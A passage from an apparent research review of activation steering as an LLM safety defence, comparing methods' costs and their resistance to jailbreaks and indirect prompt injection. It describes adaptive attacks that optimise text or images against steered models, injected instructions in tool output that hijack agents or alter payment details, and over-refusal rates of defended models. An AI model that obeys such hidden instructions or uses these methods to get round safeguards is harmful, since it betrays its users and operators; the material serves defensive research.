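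Directions from the residual stream can work. Arditi and colleagues induced refusals with them, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that theirs worked too, within a narrow range of low strengths. Their vectors were not trained, but the finding matters for learned methods because AlphaSteer's target r is also a difference of means. Fitting AlphaSteer to a vector measured at the fresh output would show whether the place of measurement matters for that method.

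On Falcon-Mamba, the detector made steering selective. The model refused 12% of harmless but alarming prompts with the detector, the same as with no defence, but 86% when the same vector was used without it. However, returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired protected the model just as well. On a harder set of harmless prompts, steering led to refusals 46.3% of the time and the fixed refusal rule 47.5%, so steering barely reduced the refusals caused by the detector's mistakes.

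This is a strong argument for the simpler rule if an operator only wants refusals. Steering could still be worthwhile for an operator who wants a more helpful response than a fixed message. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to provide one by steering the model to refuse and then suggest a constructive alternative.

### Reasoning models

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and say its effect on larger models and on reasoning models is unknown. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more chances to depart from the behaviour that the steering started.

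The available evidence on reasoning models is mixed and concerns simpler edits. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested a difference-of-means refusal direction on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering. *Self-Guard* (2026) reports that a safety vector raised the probability of refusal in reasoning models of every size tested, once something had prompted the model to consider safety.

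*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) added a refusal direction to several models, including OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS. With steering, GPT-OSS refused 53% of jailbreak prompts. The matching test on harmless prompts failed a manual check of the outputs, so it is unclear whether steering made the model refuse only harmful requests.

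## What each method costs to train and run

A written instruction needs no training, and a single steering vector takes a few minutes to train. A hypernetwork needs more than a million training examples, but it can then handle a new instruction without further training. An operator uses some resources once per model, some once per concept and some for every generated token. The method that uses the fewest resources therefore depends on how many concepts the operator works with and how much text the model generates.

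In the table, d is the number of entries in an activation, which is 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. A teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. A dash marks a missing value and is not evidence that the value is low.

| Method | Trained parameters | Training | Examples | Search for settings | Extra work when running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0 | None | None | Wording | A longer context |
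| Single vector, RePS | d | 5–8 minutes per concept | 72 pairs per concept | 72 or 168 runs, then a strength for each concept | One addition per token |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 8d per square weight matrix | Not reported separately | 72 pairs per concept | 72 or 168 runs, then a strength for each concept | None if merged |
| AlphaSteer | d² per steered layer | 90 seconds per model | About 14,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful prompts | Layers and strength for each model | A d × d matrix product per steered layer |
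| DSAS gates | d + 1 per steered layer | Milliseconds per layer, once the activations exist | 32 undesired and 32 neutral sentences | An overall strength | One dot product per steered layer |
| HyperSteer | About 2.6 billion for Gemma 2 2B | 88 teraFLOPs per concept to match ReFT-r1, with 16,000 concepts | 72 for each of about 16,000 concepts | Number of runs not reported | One hypernetwork pass per prompt; time not reported |
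| FLAS | 97.6 million for Gemma 2 2B, 255 million for 9B | – | The same set as HyperSteer | No strength search | Three passes through a one-layer network per token |
| PSR | 2d + 1 per steered layer | – | – | A strength for each trait | One dot product and one addition per steered layer |

### Training one concept at a time

Wu and colleagues report that training with RePS takes 5 to 8 minutes per concept, so one AxBench set of 500 concepts takes about 42 to 67 GPU-hours, and 16,000 concepts take about 1,300 to 2,100. Each concept trains independently, so ten GPUs can finish in a tenth of the time. These estimates are rough because the hardware ranged from an RTX A6000 with 49 GB of memory to an H200 with 144 GB, and Wu and colleagues don't give separate times for each model.

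Much of this time goes to the preference objective. For each pair, RePS computes four response probabilities, two with the vector added and two with the nulling edit, whereas the language-modelling loss needs one. With the settings Wu and colleagues chose for vectors, RePS also makes 18 passes through the data, compared with 6 for language modelling on Gemma 2 2B and 12 on the 9B model. RePS therefore needs very roughly 12 times as much computation on the smaller model and 6 times as much on the larger one. The total is still small for a handful of concepts but becomes substantial for thousands.

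Choosing a strength for each concept requires generating and rating more responses. Generating the evaluation responses took less than 5 minutes with a limit of 128 tokens per response and 5 to 10 minutes with a limit of 768. If these times are also per concept, evaluation can take as long as training. AxBench's procedure generates 140 responses per concept and asks the judge for three ratings of each, for a total of 420 ratings per concept, or 210,000 for 500 concepts.

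### The search for settings

Before training any of these vectors, Wu and colleagues had to find good settings. For Gemma 2, they tried every combination of two batch sizes, two learning rates, three training lengths, two dropout rates and three layers, a total of 72 runs for each pairing of a method with an objective. For Gemma 3, they tried seven layers instead of three, which raised the number to 168 runs per pairing. They report about 1,000 runs in total.

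Each run covered three concepts. If each concept took the usual 5 to 8 minutes, a search of 168 runs took another 42 to 67 hours of training, about as long as training a set of 500 vectors. The full 1,000 runs took perhaps 250 to 400 hours, not counting evaluation. The true figure could differ considerably because training lengths varied threefold between runs.

An operator runs this search once per model, so it adds little to the total time for someone training thousands of vectors. Training only three vectors takes 15 to 24 minutes, while a search of 72 runs takes 18 to 29 hours. Reusing published settings saves most of that search time, but only for a model that someone has already tuned. The layer in particular needs checking on each new model because steering scores vary so much between layers.

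AlphaSteer has fewer settings to search, but Sheng and colleagues still chose the layers and the share of unused directions by checking how well the edit separated harmless from harmful prompts. They also set a different steering factor for each of their three main models, from 0.14 for Gemma to 0.5 for Llama. Prompting also involves searching for good wording, but nobody in these comparisons measured how long that takes.

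### When a shared network repays its training

HyperSteer replaces thousands of separate training runs with one large one. To find out when this saves computation, Sun and colleagues compared it with ReFT-r1, the best vector method in the original AxBench tests:

1. They trained ReFT-r1 vectors for ten concepts and recorded the lowest average loss. Each vector took about 666 teraFLOPs.
2. They trained HyperSteer on sets of between 10 and 16,000 concepts, with the same ten concepts in every set.
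3. They stopped each run when HyperSteer reached ReFT-r1's loss on those ten concepts.
4. They divided the computation used by the number of concepts in the set.

The results closely fit the curve

teraFLOPs per concept = 87.7 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034 × number of concepts)

The curve falls because the concepts share one network, and what it learns from some concepts evidently helps with others. ReFT-r1 trains each vector from scratch, so its compute per concept stays roughly constant. The table gives the values implied by the curve, in teraFLOPs.

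| Concepts | HyperSteer, per concept | HyperSteer, total | ReFT-r1, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,558 | 15,600 | 6,700 |
| 284 | 667 | 189,000 | 189,000 |
| 1,000 | 138 | 138,000 | 666,000 |
| 16,000 | 88 | 1.4 million | 10.7 million |

HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 need the same amount of computation at about 284 concepts. With ten concepts, HyperSteer needs more than twice as much as ReFT-r1, and with 16,000 it needs less than a seventh as much. The fitted curve gives a lower total for 1,000 concepts than for 284. Extra concepts may speed up learning that much, but the drop could also be an artefact of the fit, so the figure of 284 is only approximate.

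The comparison also measures only the computation needed to match ReFT-r1's loss, whereas the HyperSteer model with the published scores made three full passes through its data. The ten test concepts were always in the training set, so the curve does not show how much computation is needed for good results on new concepts. Sun and colleagues write in their conclusion that HyperSteer reaches the same "held-out loss" with fewer updates, but their method section describes a held-in test. ReFT-r1 is also a weaker baseline than RePS. Since RePS probably needs more computation per vector, HyperSteer might match its efficiency at fewer concepts than it needs to match ReFT-r1's, but no one has published that comparison.

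Separate vectors are cheaper for an operator who wants to enforce a few fixed rules. A shared network makes more sense for a service whose customers write their own instructions, because it can immediately produce an edit for a rule nobody anticipated. It needs broad training to do that well. AxBench's public dataset, for example, covers 16,000 concepts with about 1.15 million sample responses, but an operator who needs another kind of concept, such as refusal rules, would have to produce comparable data.

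HyperSteer's network also has to make up for the compute used to train it before the base model changes, because a new base model generally requires training the network again. Separate vectors generally need retraining too, but an operator can retrain only those still in use.

Separate vectors for 16,000 concepts take less storage than a shared network. Each activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so the vectors total about 37 million numbers, fewer than the parameters of either HyperSteer or FLAS. The advantage of a shared network is that it also covers new concepts.

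### Fitting an edit without gradient descent

AlphaSteer and the basic version of DSAS are much faster to fit because they avoid gradient descent through the language model. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sheng and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer in 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning the model to refuse on the same amount of data. The 90 seconds may leave out the time to run about 16,000 prompts through the model, because their description of the algorithm starts from existing activations. For most operators, collecting those prompts is probably more work than the computation, especially since AlphaSteer refused many more harmless questions when it had only 3,000 benign examples.

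DSAS needs far less data, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained its gates on 64 sentences with an ordinary 24-core processor. They first reduced each activation to five numbers, which made training 40 times faster for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 57 times faster for Gemma 2 2B. After training, they folded this reduction into the gate's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. DSAS still needs a steering edit to scale, and any data and compute for that edit are additional.

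### The cost of every token

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also provide the most useful speed measurements. They measured how many tokens per second two Qwen2.5 models generated on an A100 GPU, with either one response at a time or 64 at once.

| Model and responses at once | No steering | Vectors | Vectors with DSAS gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 1 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B, 64 | 1,694 | 1,652 | 1,570 |
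| 7B, 1 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| 7B, 64 | 1,696 | 1,656 | 1,626 |

Vectors slowed generation by 2% to 3% in these tests, and vectors with gates slowed it by 4% to 7%. The vectors were applied throughout the model, so a RePS vector at one layer should slow generation even less. Vectors and gates together added 8.5% to the time the 7B model took to read a single prompt of 256 tokens, but almost nothing for one of 1,024.

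These slowdowns are much larger than the extra arithmetic can explain. A gate needs 2d + 2 operations per token in each layer, or about 200,000 per token across the whole 7B model, which performs about 15 billion operations per token. Most of the delay must come from the fixed overhead of launching many small operations. The two models also ran at nearly the same speed although one is almost five times larger, so fixed overhead probably took up most of the baseline time too. On a server with better-optimised software, the same edits could take up a larger share of the time unless they were optimised too.

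A written instruction adds most of its delay before the answer begins. In the same tests, reading 1,024 tokens instead of 256 took the 7B model an extra 45 milliseconds for one prompt, slightly longer than generating one token, and an extra 3.6 seconds for 64 prompts at once. Steering every layer with vectors added about 0.9 milliseconds per step in both cases, or roughly 0.45 seconds over a 500-token answer. Even a very long instruction can therefore add less delay than the vectors for a single user, but on a busy server the vectors add less. Most instructions are much shorter than the 768 extra tokens tested here, so the difference is usually small.

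An operator can further reduce the compute an instruction needs by placing it first. Later tokens do not affect the activations of earlier ones, so a server can process a fixed opening once and reuse the result for every user. The server cannot reuse results this way for an instruction placed after the user's message, a placement that did better against many-shot jailbreaking.

AlphaSteer does more computation at run time than it needs to. Sheng and colleagues call the overhead negligible but give no timings. For Llama 3.1 8B, its steering matrix adds 16.8 million multiplications per token to each steered layer, which already performs about 218 million, so the increase is about 8%. The matrix reduces to a refusal vector and a second vector that sets its strength, so an operator could store only those two vectors (8,192 numbers in total) and get the same edit from a dot product and an addition.

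HyperSteer runs its hypernetwork once per prompt, and generating the answer then takes no more compute than ordinary steering. The hypernetwork for Gemma 2 2B is as large as the model, so a 20-token instruction takes about as much arithmetic as 20 extra tokens of prompt. Memory is probably the greater burden, because the server has to hold two networks of that size. An operator could store each vector and unload the hypernetwork only with the no-context version, which scores lower.

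In FLAS, Jin and colleagues encode the concept's description once and reuse the result, but they run the network three times per token. Judging by parameter counts, this adds roughly 11% to the arithmetic for Gemma 2 2B and 8% for the 9B model. Using one step instead of three would reduce this to about 4% and 3%, but also lower the score considerably. Ten steps would add about 37% on the smaller model without a reliable gain.

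Even unmerged, a rank-4 LoRA adapter adds only about 0.2% to the multiplications for a large square weight matrix. Serving many customers at once is harder, because the server has to apply a different pair of thin matrices to each customer's tokens at every adapted weight matrix. Steering vectors can also differ between customers, but the server only has to add each customer's vector to the activations for that customer's response.

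### Who can use each method

Every steering method in the table needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a hosted model can use one only if the provider offers it. RePS, LoRA, HyperSteer and FLAS require gradients through the model during training, which takes more memory than running it. AlphaSteer and the basic DSAS gates need only recorded activations. Sheng and colleagues used a single A40 graphics processor, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues say that one A40 is enough to reproduce all their experiments. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on a single A100 with 80 GB of memory, so a small laboratory can train even this hypernetwork, at least for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

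## 2026: attacks aimed at the steering itself

Most of the attack results so far come from static attacks. In 2026, several teams attacked the steered models directly, and the defences usually did worse. BarrierSteer, a learned defence published in February, stopped every static attack on Gemma 2 9B, but an adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time. CounterSteer, published in September, held up much better against an attacker who knew its exact steering vector. However, its vector is a difference of means, and its designer does not claim robustness to white-box attacks.

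### What a fair test needs

Steering changes which prompts get past a model's safety training, so old attacks can fail while new ones succeed. In one *CounterSteer* test, an optimiser fitted strings of text to an unsteered model. The strings worked on 5 of 8 samples without steering and on none with it, but the test does not show whether strings fitted to the steered model would work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

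A fair test starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, who designed CounterSteer, tests attackers with three levels of access:

- An attacker with black-box access tries different wordings and sees only the defended model's output.
- An attacker with the public weights and the published method builds a copy of the defence and attacks that.
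- An attacker with the exact vector and steering factor computes gradients through the defended model.

The steering has to be on both while the attacker searches and when the tester scores the final attack. Otherwise, the search finds text that works on the unsteered model instead of the one being tested.

The attacker also needs enough attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 24 attempts would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, but the success rate still depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes. Testing on only a few requests also leaves the success rate uncertain. When an attack fails on all 12 samples, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still reaches 24%.

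Finally, a tester has to report over-refusal and usefulness along with attack success. Russinovich tested a filter that deletes suspicious material before the model reads it. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, it reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 1%, but the model completed only 58% as many harmless tasks as before. For his own defence, he required that the defended model not fail to act more often than the undefended model does when nobody is attacking it. This prevents a defence from scoring well by making the model do nothing.

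### BarrierSteer: a learned boundary

AlphaSteer and DSAS learn how strongly to apply an edit. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, instead learn a boundary between safe and unsafe activations, and correct an activation only when it is on the unsafe side. They train the boundary as follows:

1. Run the model on attacked harmful requests, and have a separate classifier label each response safe or unsafe.
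2. Record the activation of every response token at layer 20, and give it the label of the whole response. This produces about 2.75 million labelled activations per model.
3. Train four small networks, each of which turns an activation h into one number, b(h). A value of zero or more means safe.

The loss is

loss = sum over safe activations and networks of max(0, −b(h)) + λ × sum over unsafe activations of max(0, lowest b(h) + ε)

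Here ε is a safety margin and λ sets the weight of the second part. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two networks output 1 and −0.2 for an activation. If the activation is labelled safe, it adds 0.2 to the loss, because every network should accept it. If it is labelled unsafe, it adds λ × 0.3, because one network should reject it by at least ε. The labels are crude, since the harmless opening words of a harmful response also count as unsafe.

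When the model runs, a smooth formula combines the four numbers into a single value B, which is close to the lowest of them. If B is below zero, the method looks at how the activation moved from the previous token to the current one and finds the closest movement u that satisfies

gradient of B · u + α × B(current activation) ≥ 0

The new activation is the previous activation plus u. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

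Suppose B is the activation's first entry minus 1, so its gradient is (1, 0). The previous activation is (0.5, 1) and the current one is (0, 3), so B is −1 and the movement is (−0.5, 2). With α at 0.1, the first entry of u must be at least 0.1. The closest such movement is (0.1, 2), so the new activation is (0.6, 3). B is now −0.4, so the activation is closer to the safe region but still outside it. With α at 1, the new activation is (1.5, 3), which is inside.

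The method comes from control theory, where engineers use similar boundaries to keep machines within safe limits. Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the condition above and that, under a simplified model of how activations change, it moves an unsafe activation towards the learned safe region. These results do not guarantee safe text, because the learned boundary can be wrong and later layers can still produce a harmful response from an activation that looks safe.

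A formula gives the correction directly, so correcting a token takes 2.4 milliseconds on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2. SaP, an earlier method that uses straight boundaries and runs gradient descent at each token, takes 191 milliseconds.

### BarrierSteer under static and adaptive attack

Tran and colleagues tested the defence on 80 harmful requests that they had left out of training, using nine existing kinds of attack, all of which they had also used to produce the training data. The adaptive attack was not in the training data, and it searched for prompts while the steering was active.

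They also tested ReFT-r1, the trained vector that did best in the original AxBench results, after fitting it to the same safety data. In the table, the static rate is the average over the nine attacks, and the over-refusal rate is measured on harmless prompts that sound alarming. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give accuracy.

| Model and defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
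|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 19.5 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ReFT-r1 | 12.3 | 65.3 | 36.8 | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, BarrierSteer | 0.0 | 53.0 | 32.0 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B, none | 51.2 | 74.0 | 20.4 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Ministral 8B, ReFT-r1 | 37.6 | 68.0 | 15.2 | 63.9 | 65.3 |
| Ministral 8B, BarrierSteer | 0.8 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, none | 6.1 | 72.0 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 20.9 |
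| Llama 2 7B, ReFT-r1 | 3.4 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, BarrierSteer | 1.3 | 1.6 | 43.4 | 46.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B, none | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B, ReFT-r1 | 4.2 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 55.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B, BarrierSteer | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |

BarrierSteer's static rates are all below 1.5%, while its adaptive rates range from 1.6% to 53%. The static results alone don't show that the defence works very well on Llama and poorly on Gemma against adaptive attacks. Tran and colleagues themselves warn against reading a near-zero static rate as "absolute robustness".

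The Gemma result also varies widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Removing a fixed direction from Gemma's activations did better against the adaptive attack, at 32%, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 74% to 50% and raised over-refusal to 43%.

The table also makes the method look easier to use than it is. Tran and colleagues write that all the table's BarrierSteer results use a strength α of 0.01, but their fuller results show that only the Qwen row does. The other three rows match the results for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence, and 61% of the time on Ministral. Using 0.1 for Qwen would have reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 13% but raised over-refusal to 60%. An operator would therefore have to tune the strength for each model, and would need to test it against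 an adaptive attack. On Gemma, static attacks never succeeded at six of the seven strengths tested, while the adaptive attack succeeded between 53% and 73% of the time at those six.

Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost half, but the correction may not be the cause. Accuracy fell just as far with the correction at a tenth of the strength, and with three other steering methods, including SaP. Something these tests had in common may be responsible.

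The ReFT-r1 results are a rare adaptive test of a vector trained by gradient descent. The vector gave little protection on Gemma and Ministral. It halved the adaptive rate on Llama, and it made Qwen refuse 77% of the harmless prompts. Tran and colleagues used a single fixed strength and left out the penalty normally included in ReFT-r1's loss, so a more careful version might do better.

BarrierSteer also did better than a written reminder to behave responsibly, placed in both the system prompt and the user's message. With the reminder, the adaptive attack succeeded 66% of the time on Gemma, 74% on Ministral and 40% on Qwen. It succeeded only 2% of the time on Llama, but the reminder also led Llama to refuse 68% of the harmless prompts.

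Tran and colleagues tested whether the correction adds anything to the detector by using the same boundary on Gemma to switch two ordinary edits on and off. Static attacks succeeded 18% of the time with an added vector, 12.5% with a removed direction, and 0% with BarrierSteer. The correction therefore matters, at least against static attacks. But they did not compare it with the simplest alternative, a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fires, which did as well as steering in Bosco and Srinivasan's tests.

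### CounterSteer: instructions hidden in retrieved text

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in web pages, emails or other material that an AI agent reads. The attacker never talks to the agent, so there may be no harmful request for a refusal vector to detect.

CounterSteer subtracts a vector from the activation of every token that comes from a tool, such as a search engine or an email reader, then rescales the result to the activation's original length. For example, subtracting (3, 0) from (3, 4) gives (0, 4), which the method stretches to (0, 5). It does this only while the model reads the tool output, and it does not edit the user's message or the tokens that the model writes. Because the edit applies to all tool output, there is no detector for an attacker to fool.

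Russinovich computed the vector as a difference of means between cases where the model followed a hidden instruction and cases where it did not. He kept a vector only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer hidden instructions and, where he could measure it, adding it made the model follow more. This ruled out some promising candidates, including a direction that cleanly separated followed from ignored instructions but left the attack success rate at 30% when used for steering.

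On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, CounterSteer reduced the attack success rate from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters. The models still completed 93–100% as many harmless tasks as they did without it.

Those attacks were static, but Russinovich also ran an automated attacker that rewrites the hidden instruction after seeing how the defended agent responds. After six rounds, its average success rate on GPT-OSS 20B was 67% without a defence and 17.5% with CounterSteer. On Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, the figures were 73% and 19%. On Llama 3.1 8B, CounterSteer reduced the rate only from 38% to 31%. For comparison, the rate on GPT-OSS was 47% to 59% with three defences that rely on written instructions or markers, and 16% with a fine-tuned version of the model.

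Most of CounterSteer's remaining failures did not depend on the rewriting. On GPT-OSS, the attacker's starting texts alone had a success rate of 14.7%. Many of the failures came from banking tasks in which the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified. The attacker could then add a false item to a bill, and the false item contains no instruction for the steering to suppress.

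### When the attacker knows the vector

The table covers the other attacks on GPT-OSS 20B. In a tool hijack, the attacker makes the agent use a tool the user did not ask for. In parameter manipulation, the agent performs the right action but with a detail the attacker chose, such as a different recipient for an email.

| Attack | Samples | Successes without steering | Successes with CounterSteer |
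|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks from a public contest | 2,052 | 128 | 0 |
| Search over 24 wordings, tool hijack | 18 | – | 3 |
| Search over 24 wordings, parameter manipulation | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Text optimised on a copy of the defence | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Text optimised through the exact vector, tool hijack | 52 | 22 | 2 |
| Text optimised through the exact vector, parameter manipulation | 52 | 28 | 1 |

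The contest replay has by far the largest sample, but it is a static test. The contestants wrote their attacks for other models, and only 6% of those attacks worked on unsteered GPT-OSS.

The clearest weakness appeared in the search over wordings, even though this attacker sees only the model's output. Russinovich had fitted the vector to hidden instructions that claim authority, and it has less effect on mildly worded ones. For parameter manipulation, an average attempt succeeded 30% of the time with steering and 71% without it. Steering therefore helps against a single attempt but protects much less against an attacker who can keep trying. The attack succeeded against the fine-tuned model on only 1 of the 18 samples, although that model's training had included the same kinds of wording.

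The edit may come too early to prevent parameter manipulation. Probes on the hidden text barely predicted whether the model would adopt the attacker's value, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is guessing. Probes at the point where the model wrote the value scored between 0.82 and 0.90. But adding an edit while the model wrote its response helped little. Attacks succeeded on 4 of 65 samples with the extra edit, compared with 5 of 65 without it.

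In the exact-vector tests, tool hijacks succeeded 3.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 13%). Russinovich declines to claim white-box robustness, meaning robustness to an attacker who knows everything about the defence, because the attacks were weak. On the unsteered model, the optimised text for tool hijacks succeeded on 22 of 52 samples, fewer than the 26 on which the ordinary hidden instruction succeeded.

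For parameter manipulation, he also found that the search had used the wrong target. It looked for text that would make the model act immediately, but the model reasoned first in all 306 successful attacks of this kind that he examined. When he added the model's reasoning to the target, again only one attack appeared to succeed, and on closer inspection the model had quoted the hidden instruction without following it. But in 51 of 52 cases, the search had stalled before finding a good solution. A low success rate could therefore result from either an effective defence or a weak optimiser.

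The white-box test on Qwen3 30B was inconclusive for similar reasons. It covered only 16 samples, and in 31 of 48 runs the attack was still improving when the search ended.

Russinovich also tried to exploit the fact that the edit preserves an activation's length. Subtracting the same vector turns a long activation less than a short one, so text that produces longer activations should weaken the defence. His attempts lengthened the hidden instruction's activations by less than 1% and did not raise the attack's success rate. He has not tested text optimised to contain little of the steering vector's direction, which would directly test whether an attacker's wording can cancel the edit.

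### NullSteer: an adaptive attack through images

NullSteer, the method in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, adapts AlphaSteer's null-space approach to models that take both images and text. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the steering vectors and their strengths and used gradients to alter an image. Gradient search is easier with images than with text because pixel values can change in small steps, while text changes by whole tokens.

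At one level of image alteration, jailbreaks succeeded 49.1% of the time on the undefended MiniGPT-4, a 13-billion-parameter model. With NullSteer, static attacks succeeded 13.6% of the time and adaptive attacks 19.3%. The defence kept most of its effect, and the model's score on a test of over-refusal hardly changed. This is encouraging for null-space methods, but Zhu and colleagues ran the adaptive test on only one of their three models. The test also does not show how well AlphaSteer would resist optimised text.

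### Training the weights to produce a similar shift

Activation consistency training, or ACT, changes the model's weights so that it treats a disguised request like the plain version. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, published in May 2026 by Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, tests it on five reasoning models. Each training pair consists of a plain prompt and an attacked version of it. The loss is

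loss = sum over layers and shared final tokens of |trained model's activation on the attacked prompt − original model's activation on the plain prompt|²

The shared tokens are the roughly six formatting tokens just before the model starts to write. If an activation is (4, 1) for the attacked prompt and (2, 1) for the plain one, the difference adds 4 to the loss. The original model usually refuses the plain harmful request, so matching its activations should make the trained model refuse the same request when an attack disguises it. A second term keeps activations on harmless prompts close to their original values. For jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues needed only about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts per model.

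The paper compared ACT with training the model on the same pairs to reproduce the original model's written response. Each version was attacked by a separate language model trained with reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks for it. These attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every undefended model. With ACT, the success rate fell to near zero on three of the five models. Training on written responses also helped, but less reliably.

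A prompt injection test shows that a static benchmark can rank two defences in the wrong order. On one such benchmark, attacks on GPT-OSS 20B succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on responses and 29.6% after ACT. But the adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time after training on responses and 37% after ACT. Neither defence was effective on Google's Gemma 4 E4B. On Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, training on responses did better than ACT but made the model less useful.

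ACT is relevant to steering because training shifts the activations in a roughly constant direction. Shah and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's at the shared tokens, averaged the differences for each layer and scaled each average to length one. Adding these vectors to the original Qwen3 8B made it refuse jailbreaks, while subtracting them from the trained model made it comply with them. A steering factor of 1 had little effect, but at 10 the two models had almost swapped behaviour. False refusals stayed near zero up to a factor of 5 and reached about 21% at the strongest setting.

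The shift also seems to affect the model before it begins to reason. When the researchers replaced each trained model's reasoning with reasoning in which the original model favoured compliance, the ACT model still refused, while the model trained on written responses often complied.

An operator might therefore get some of ACT's protection from vectors alone. But the adaptive results are for the model with trained weights, and Shah and colleagues leave a comparison between steering and full training to future work. They did not test gradient-based white-box attacks on either version.

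### Learned methods without an adaptive test

The studies that introduced RePS, HyperSteer, FLAS, PSR and UniSteer report no attack optimised against the steered model. Only the RePS study includes any attacks, and those use fixed messages.

AlphaSteer has been tested against more attacks than any of these, but the seven in its main test are general-purpose methods, and none was designed to target the score that sets its steering strength.

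ReFT-r1 provides the closest available evidence about RePS, since both train one fixed vector per concept. Its weak results on Gemma and Ministral are a reason for caution, but RePS uses a different objective and steers much better on AxBench, so it could also be more robust. This would be fairly easy to test, because a program already scores each of the 20 rules that Wu and colleagues used, and an automated attacker could use those scores to guide its search.

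## 2026: side effects and a controlled comparison of methods

Steering can weaken a model's refusals even when the operator uses it for a purpose unrelated to safety. Several studies from 2026 measured this effect, and one removed most of it. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published SteerScope, a controlled comparison of 23 methods. None of the activation steering methods it tested expressed a concept more strongly than a written prompt without causing more side effects.

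### Harmless purposes, weaker refusals

*Steering Externalities* gives the clearest example, with one vector for compliance and one for JSON output. It derives both from harmless data without gradient training. The compliance vector uses 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying response, and the JSON vector uses 400 instructions, each with and without a request for JSON.

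The compliance vector reduced Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 0%, but it also raised the attack success rate on 400 plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. On Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 61% to 74% and the attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%. Under an attack that searches for persuasive rewordings, Llama 2 7B's attack success rate was 77% without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

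Both vectors changed the model's token probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal usually starts. An answer that opens as a JSON object is less likely to become a refusal, because the model tends to continue what it has begun.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that every method it tested for reducing over-refusal preserved the models' general ability and their refusal of ordinary harmful requests, but made them substantially easier to jailbreak. Operators therefore need to test steered models with jailbreaks, whatever the steering is for, because ordinary harmful requests do not always reveal this weakness.

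### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested which vectors do this damage. They computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness from matched multiple-choice pairs, the method of Panickssery and colleagues. They applied these vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and used two simple attack templates, one that forbids apologies and disclaimers and one that makes the model start its answer with a given sentence.

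Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a template, the change was usually less than 15 points, but steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%.

A trait's name is a poor predictor of how steering towards it affects jailbreaking. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems generally made the models harder to jailbreak, even though the trait sounds risky. The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. With the sentence-opening template, it explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors on five of the six models. There was no relationship on the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B.

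On Qwen2.5 32B, the fitted line has a slope of −193, so even a small overlap with the refusal direction can matter. If one vector's cosine similarity with that direction is 0.1 lower than another's, each unit of steering factor raises the attack success rate by about 19 more points.

The slope was steeper for larger models, and Li and colleagues conclude that these are more sensitive to the overlap. But they used the same steering factors for every model without first scaling the vectors to equal length, so the larger models may have received stronger edits. Judging by the reported significance levels, they also estimated each model's slope from only about nine vectors, which is a small sample.

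### Removing the unsafe part of a vector

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, subtracting that direction from the vector should repair it. Li and colleagues found that this helped. In August 2026, Li and Kasneci found in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that subtraction often did not help enough, and they trained a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST (for constrained ablation), is unrelated to conditional activation steering, which has the same abbreviation.

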